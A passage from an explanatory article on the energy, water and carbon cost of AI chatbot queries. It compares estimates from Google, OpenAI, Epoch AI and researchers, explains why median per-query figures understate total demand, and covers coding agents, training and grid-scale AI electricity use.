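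The 0.24 Wh figure excludes training, data storage, users' own devices and the networks outside Google's data centres. It covers only text prompts, not images or video. Savannah Goodman of Google told reporters that the company had started with text because that was the most consistent request, according to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts*. Mytton notes in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that the figure also excludes the AI summaries in Google Search and the models that Google sells to other companies. Including training could raise the figure considerably. Ostrovsky's 2026 figure for a free chatbot's reply, which includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, is about 0.6 Wh.

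Google's figure is a better test of Epoch AI's estimate than Altman's is. It shows that a large commercial chatbot can answer an ordinary prompt using a few tenths of a watt-hour, including the energy for idle machines and cooling. But Gemini runs on different models and mostly on different chips, and Google didn't publish the length of the replies. Gemini used nearly three times as much energy per token as Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4o if its replies averaged 150 tokens, and about half as much if they averaged 800. The order of magnitude of Epoch AI's estimate is well supported, but the close match between 0.24 and 0.3 Wh is probably a coincidence.

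### Water and carbon per query

The sharpest criticism of Google's paper was about water and carbon. In *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, Calma quoted two researchers whose estimates Google had called too high: Alex de Vries-Gao, who had published the 3 Wh figure in 2023 as Alex de Vries, and Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside. Ren accused Google of "hiding the critical information".

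Google's figure of "five drops" of water, 0.26 millilitres, covers what its data centres evaporate for cooling. Ren and de Vries-Gao objected that it leaves out the water used by power stations. Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, which defends Google, cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figure of 4.52 litres of power-station water per kWh. For 0.24 Wh, that adds about 1.1 millilitres, four times the amount Google reported. The critics were right that most of the water was missing, but the total of 1.3 millilitres is still about a quarter of a teaspoon, far below the 10 to 50 millilitres that Ren's team had estimated for a response from the older GPT-3.

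The dispute over carbon is similar. Google reported 0.03 grams of CO2e per prompt using a market-based factor of 94 grams per kWh, which credits the company for the clean electricity it buys. The location-based factor, which reflects the grids where its data centres are located, was 345 grams. Ren and de Vries-Gao said Google should have reported results on both bases. Google did publish both factors, and recalculating with the location-based one gives about 0.09 grams per prompt, including 0.01 for hardware.

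| Disclosure | Water per query | CO2e per query | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, average query | 0.32 mL | none given | not stated |
| Mistral, 400-token response | 45 mL | 1.14 g | life cycle, with location-based electricity and manufacturing |
| Google, median prompt, as published | 0.26 mL | 0.03 g | cooling water; market-based electricity and hardware |
| Google, median prompt, recalculated | 1.3 mL | 0.09 g | power-station water added; location-based electricity |

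Recalculating Google's figures narrows the gap between Google and Mistral, but Mistral's response still has about 12 times the carbon footprint and uses more than 30 times as much water.

Altman's water figure probably covers cooling alone, as Google's does. Dividing 0.32 millilitres by 0.34 Wh gives 0.95 litres per kWh, which is close to the 1.15 litres that Google's data centres use on site and much too low to include the water used by an average American power station. In September 2026, however, Altman said on a podcast that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one Californian almond, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water*. He described this figure as "total true water accounting" but warned that he was quoting from memory.

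The Free Press Journal compared this with a 2019 estimate of 3.56 litres per almond, which gives 0.09 millilitres per query. That is less than a third of the 2025 figure, though a full accounting should give more water than cooling alone. The two statements agree only if an almond takes about 12 litres, in which case Altman may have been restating the old number. Experts interviewed for CalMatters' *Is Sam Altman right that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?* (2026) said public data are too sparse to check the claim.

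### Eight watt-hours in May 2024

Google also reported that the energy used by its median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. It attributed a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier. *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025) presents the fall as a success of Google's engineering and notes in a footnote that no independent third party has verified the data.

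Neither document gives the May 2024 figure in watt-hours, but multiplying 0.24 Wh by 33 gives about 8 Wh. If that is right, the median Gemini prompt in May 2024 used more than twice the 3 Wh then cited for ChatGPT. It would also fall within de Vries's doubtful range of 6.9 to 8.9 Wh per search for a Google that used AI in every search. This makes it hard to argue that 3 Wh was always absurdly high for a commercial chatbot.

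The 8 Wh figure is hard to interpret, however. OpenAI released GPT-4o that same month, and Epoch AI's estimate for it is 27 times lower. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about chips and reply length, a model would need 2.7 trillion active parameters to use 8 Wh. Google doesn't say which model served its median prompt in 2024, or how long the replies were. Part of the fall may also come from how Google defines its median. The company lists the small models Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite among the improvements. Once a small model answers enough prompts to include the 50th percentile, the published figure immediately drops to that model's average. Users who stayed with a larger model would have seen a smaller improvement, or none.

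So Google's baseline doesn't support the 3 Wh figure for ChatGPT, but it does show how quickly any such figure can go out of date. For Gemini, 3 Wh would have been less than half the true value in May 2024 and more than twelve times the true value a year later.

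## From one query to total demand, 2025 and 2026

Whether a query takes 0.3 or 3 Wh makes little difference to one person's electricity use. The average American household uses over 28,000 Wh a day, according to Epoch AI. Someone who sends 100 queries a day would use 30 Wh at 0.3 Wh per query, or about 0.1 percent of that total, and about 1 percent at 3 Wh per query. Few people send that many. *How Hungry is AI?* cites a Reuters figure of about eight queries a day for the average ChatGPT user in April 2025, or 2.4 Wh at Epoch AI's rate.

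### The personal argument and its critics

Hannah Ritchie's *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?* makes this argument using the older figure of 3 Wh per query. Britain generates about 12,000 Wh of electricity per person per day, counting industry and services as well as homes. Ten queries at 3 Wh are 0.25 percent of that, and 100 are 2.5 percent. Ritchie's advice to stop worrying therefore doesn't depend on Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh estimate, which she noted would make these shares ten times smaller.

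In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, Andy Masley converts 0.3 Wh per prompt to emissions. He adds training, chip manufacture, idle machines and cooling, and assumes data centres use dirtier electricity than average. His total is 0.28 grams of CO2 per prompt, about 1/150,000 of an average American's daily emissions. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, calculated that Altman's 0.34 Wh is about as much energy as 5 to 10 seconds of Netflix streaming. He added that the AI industry as a whole has a very significant carbon footprint.

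In *We Did the Math on AI’s Energy Footprint*, MIT Technology Review journalists O'Donnell and Crownhart (2025) wrote that counting AI's energy use tends to end in scolding individuals or pointing at bigger polluters, and that both reactions "dodge the point". Governments and companies are planning the energy supply around AI, however little a single query uses.

In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, Masley replied that he had written only about individual use, because many people feel guilty about it and shame others for it. He expects AI to take up a large part of the grid and wants much stricter regulation of AI companies. But he thinks comparisons matter because climate campaigners have limited time and need to know which sources of emissions are large.

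He also objected to the article's main example, a person who asks 15 questions, makes ten images and generates three five-second videos, using 2.9 kWh in all. By the article's figures, the questions take 29 Wh, the images 12 Wh and the videos 2,832 Wh. Video accounts for more than 98 percent of the total, but readers could easily take the 2.9 kWh as a warning about chatbots.

Neither side disputes the other's main claim. Chatbot queries can be a tiny part of a person's electricity use while AI's total demand is large and growing, because most AI computing does not go into answering individuals' queries. Ritchie makes both points in the same article, as do Samaras, Strubell and Krishnan (2025) in *AI's Energy Impact Is Still Small—But How We Handle It Is Huge*.

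One of Ritchie's readers objected that small footprints add up, as they do with fast fashion, and that every user signals demand to the companies. On the first point, Masley argues that if chatbots make up 0.1 percent of each person's electricity use, they also make up 0.1 percent of everyone's combined use. That is correct, but it covers only chatbots, and a small national share does not help a place where the local grid is full. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school in Cambridge, gives the example of Nammo, an ammunition maker whose chief executive said it could not expand a Norwegian plant to supply Ukraine because a data centre serving TikTok had taken the area's surplus electricity. The school still sees little point in discouraging people from using ChatGPT on environmental grounds.

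### Testing the typical figure

*How Hungry is AI?* divides a server's energy use among the queries the server handles at once to get 0.42 Wh for a short GPT-4o query. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many queries that is, and the paper assumes eight. If the number were 16 and replies took just as long, the result would be half as large.

For OpenAI's reasoning model o3, the same method gives 7 Wh for a short query and 39 Wh for one with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output. An error in the assumed batch size would shift the figures for both models, so the ratio between them (o3 uses roughly 17 to 22 times as much energy) is probably more reliable than the watt-hour figures.

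Oviedo and colleagues estimate a median of 0.31 Wh per query for large models, or 3.91 Wh when replies are about 15 times longer. They attribute most higher estimates to unrealistic tests. When they adjust published measurements of the open model Llama 3.1 70B to the same hardware and precision, a benchmark without batching comes to about 1 Wh per query, while two run under production-like conditions come to 0.04 and 0.05 Wh.

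Their table puts de Vries's 2.9 Wh in the unrealistic group, with the description "no batching". There is no such statement in the public text of the SemiAnalysis cost model, and the model's numbers suggest that requests were batched. They imply that each server produced about 1,250 tokens per second, which it could hardly do without handling many users at once, since a single user of GPT-4 Turbo received at most about 55. The description fits the BLOOM measurement instead.

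### Why the median cannot be multiplied up

Total demand depends on the mean energy per query, which very large queries raise without changing the median. Oviedo and colleagues calculated that a billion queries a day would need 0.73 GWh a day, whereas multiplying by their median would give 0.31 GWh.

Part of the difference is a factor of 1.31 for uneven demand over the day, spare machines and networking. The remaining factor of 1.8 is the gap between median and mean, much of which comes from reply length. The model draws lengths from an exponential distribution, whose mean is 1.44 times its median, so a median of 300 tokens implies a mean of about 430.

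If a tenth of the queries are long ones, of the kind reasoning models produce, the total rises to 1.7 GWh, and that tenth uses about 60 percent of it. Epoch AI had multiplied its typical figure directly:

| One billion queries a day | Energy per day | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 0.3 Wh each | 0.3 GWh | 12.5 MW |
| Oviedo and colleagues, ordinary queries | 0.73 GWh | 30 MW |
| Oviedo and colleagues, a tenth of them long | 1.7 GWh | 71 MW |

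Oviedo and colleagues wrote that ten billion queries a day, about the number of daily web searches, would use around 1.2 TWh a year, assuming better efficiency. At 0.73 GWh per billion queries, the total would be 2.7 TWh a year. It would be 6.2 TWh if a tenth of the queries were long.

Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, applied the same reasoning to Australian universities. They simulated six kinds of request, from general chat (mean 0.26 Wh) to deep problem solving (mean 5.5 Wh). Across all requests, the median was 0.297 Wh and the mean 0.797 Wh. The most demanding 10 percent used 58 percent of the electricity.

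A university that multiplied a typical figure by the number of messages its users typed would therefore get too low a total. In the model the shortfall is a factor of about 3.4 at present levels of use and about 15 in a 2030 scenario with many agents, programs in which a model works through a task in several steps. The published results allow a breakdown:

| Source of the shortfall | 2026, present use | 2030, high use |
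|---|---|---|
| Mean instead of median | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Model calls per typed message | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| More demanding calls and added text | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Combined | 3.4 | 15 |

These are model results, and nobody has metered a university's AI use to check them. The factor of 2.7 depends on a mix of tasks that Garland and Heneghan call illustrative. They assumed that general chat makes up only 20 to 40 percent of what people ask, and a larger share would reduce the mean. The 2030 factor depends mostly on guesses about how many calls agents make and how much text they add to each one. Added text accounts for 43 percent of the electricity in that scenario. Oviedo and colleagues point out that servers can avoid much of this work by storing text they have already processed.

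The 2030 scenario also assumes today's efficiency. Efficiency would have to improve 17-fold to bring a university's electricity use back to the 2026 level. An eightfold improvement would leave it at about twice that level.

The median of 0.297 Wh supports Epoch AI's figure less than it appears to. Garland and Heneghan took several inputs from Oviedo and colleagues, including the assumption that power draw is 70 percent of peak, which Epoch AI also used. Their median for general chat alone is 0.14 Wh.

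The total can be small even when the shortfall is large. For a university with 20,000 students, the model gives 17.3 MWh a year at present (range 3.1 to 47.1), which is less than two average American households use. The 2030 scenario gives 287 MWh, or about 27 households.

### Coding agents

The personal argument is weakest for people who use coding agents heavily. An agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code reads files, writes and runs programs, and corrects its own mistakes, calling the model again at each step. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) estimated the energy per token from figures for a median query and applied it to his own usage records. He arrived at about 1,300 Wh a day, which Hunner (2026) puts at 3.7 percent of the average American's electricity use, including industrial use. Couch compared this to about 4,400 typical queries or one run of a dishwasher, as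 reported by Willison (2026).

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather got a higher figure in the summer of 2026. He suspected that the 0.24 and 0.34 Wh disclosures no longer reflected how people use AI, according to Fast Company Middle East, and recorded his own use of Claude Code for eight weeks. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* gives the results. His 1,138 typed prompts led to just over 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimated that he used an average of 3.0 kWh a day (range 1.2 to 5.9), which is more than two refrigerators use and about a tenth of a household's electricity. If the average covers all 56 days, each typed prompt used around 150 Wh, or about 500 times Epoch AI's figure for a chatbot query.

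The token counts are exact, but the energy per token is an assumption. Each call involved about 230,000 tokens, nearly all of which must be input text, much of it processed repeatedly. At Epoch AI's 2.5 Wh for 10,000 input tokens, the same token counts would give 14 kWh a day. Hausfather's lower figure is plausible only because servers store the results of processing earlier input and reuse them.

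Both men are heavy users who chose to measure themselves, so their figures are weak evidence about the average programmer. The figures do show that counting a person's prompts has become a poor way to estimate their energy use.

### Training, development and manufacture

Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh covers only running a finished model. In the same article, Epoch AI estimated that training a model like GPT-4o took 20 to 25 MW for about three months, or 44 to 55 GWh. Answering a billion messages a day at 0.3 Wh each would have taken about 80 GWh over the nine months GPT-4o had been available by then. Spread over the same messages, training adds 0.16 to 0.2 Wh to each, and this amount shrinks as the model answers more of them.

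Ostrovsky reports that final training runs took less than a quarter of the computing that OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, used for research and development. Experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models took the rest.

Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot includes a share of this development energy, so it does not mean the energy used to answer a query has doubled from 0.3 Wh. Ostrovsky does not separate development from use, so the energy spent on answering could be higher or lower than in early 2025.

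Epoch AI argues that an extra query adds nothing to the energy used for training, because the model already exists and does not wear out. That is right for someone deciding whether to send one more message. But training matters for total demand, since companies train new models partly because people use the current ones. This is the stronger half of the objection from Ritchie's reader.

Epoch AI considers the energy for making chips smaller than the energy for running them, citing emissions from the BLOOM language model. Manufacturing the hardware accounted for 11.2 tonnes of CO2, and the electricity for training accounted for 24.7 tonnes. BLOOM trained on clean French electricity, and its training emissions would have been 5 to 10 times higher on a typical grid. Manufacturing's share of the energy must therefore be smaller than its share of the emissions.

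The other evidence comes from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. Its factories drew an average of 2.7 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, roughly as much as the GPUs it made that year draw. But GPUs run for several years, and much of TSMC's electricity goes to making other kinds of chips. This comparison leaves out memory chips and buildings, so it supports only a rough conclusion.

### Tens of gigawatts

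By mid-2026, according to Ostrovsky, AI computing worldwide was drawing tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State at peak demand. Chatbot messages account for very little of that. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June. If each sent 26 messages a week, the 2025 average that Garland and Heneghan cite, the total would be 3.7 billion a day. Those messages would need 46 MW at 0.3 Wh each, or about 120 MW at Garland and Heneghan's mean of 0.8 Wh, which is around 1 percent of even 10 GW. Using 10 GW at 0.3 Wh per query would take 800 billion queries a day, or 100 for every person on Earth.

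A calculation by Masley shows a similar gap in 2025. He took a high estimate of the chips that Microsoft and OpenAI owned, equivalent to 800,000 H100s, and assumed that they all ran at full power and only answered ChatGPT prompts, a billion a day. Each prompt would then use 13.4 Wh. Masley meant this as an upper limit, and it is too high to help decide between 0.3 and 3 Wh. But if 0.3 Wh was about right, ChatGPT's messages needed about 2 percent of the chips' full power.

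The rest of AI's demand includes training and experiments, agents, video, business software and other companies' products, but the companies have not published a breakdown. Willison (2025) complained that discussions of energy use lump together anything that could be called AI. Figures for data centres are broader still, because AI is only one of the things they run. Data centres used around 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus*.

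Ostrovsky estimates that AI uses a few percent of US electricity, compared with 12 percent for air conditioning and 8 percent for lighting. The power that data centres need has roughly doubled every year. If that continues, American AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade, not far below the 120 GW that all of American industry averaged in 2025. The change looks smaller worldwide. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) cites an IEA forecast that data-centre demand will more than double by 2030, and attributes less than a tenth of this decade's growth in electricity demand to AI.

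Ostrovsky writes that wholesale electricity prices rose 76 percent in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, and that an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some analysts blame faulty demand forecasts instead.

Using less energy per query does not guarantee a lower total. Oviedo and colleagues think that better models, software and chips could together cut the energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20, but they warn that greater efficiency also encourages more and longer use. According to Ostrovsky, larger models and growing demand have so far outweighed the savings.
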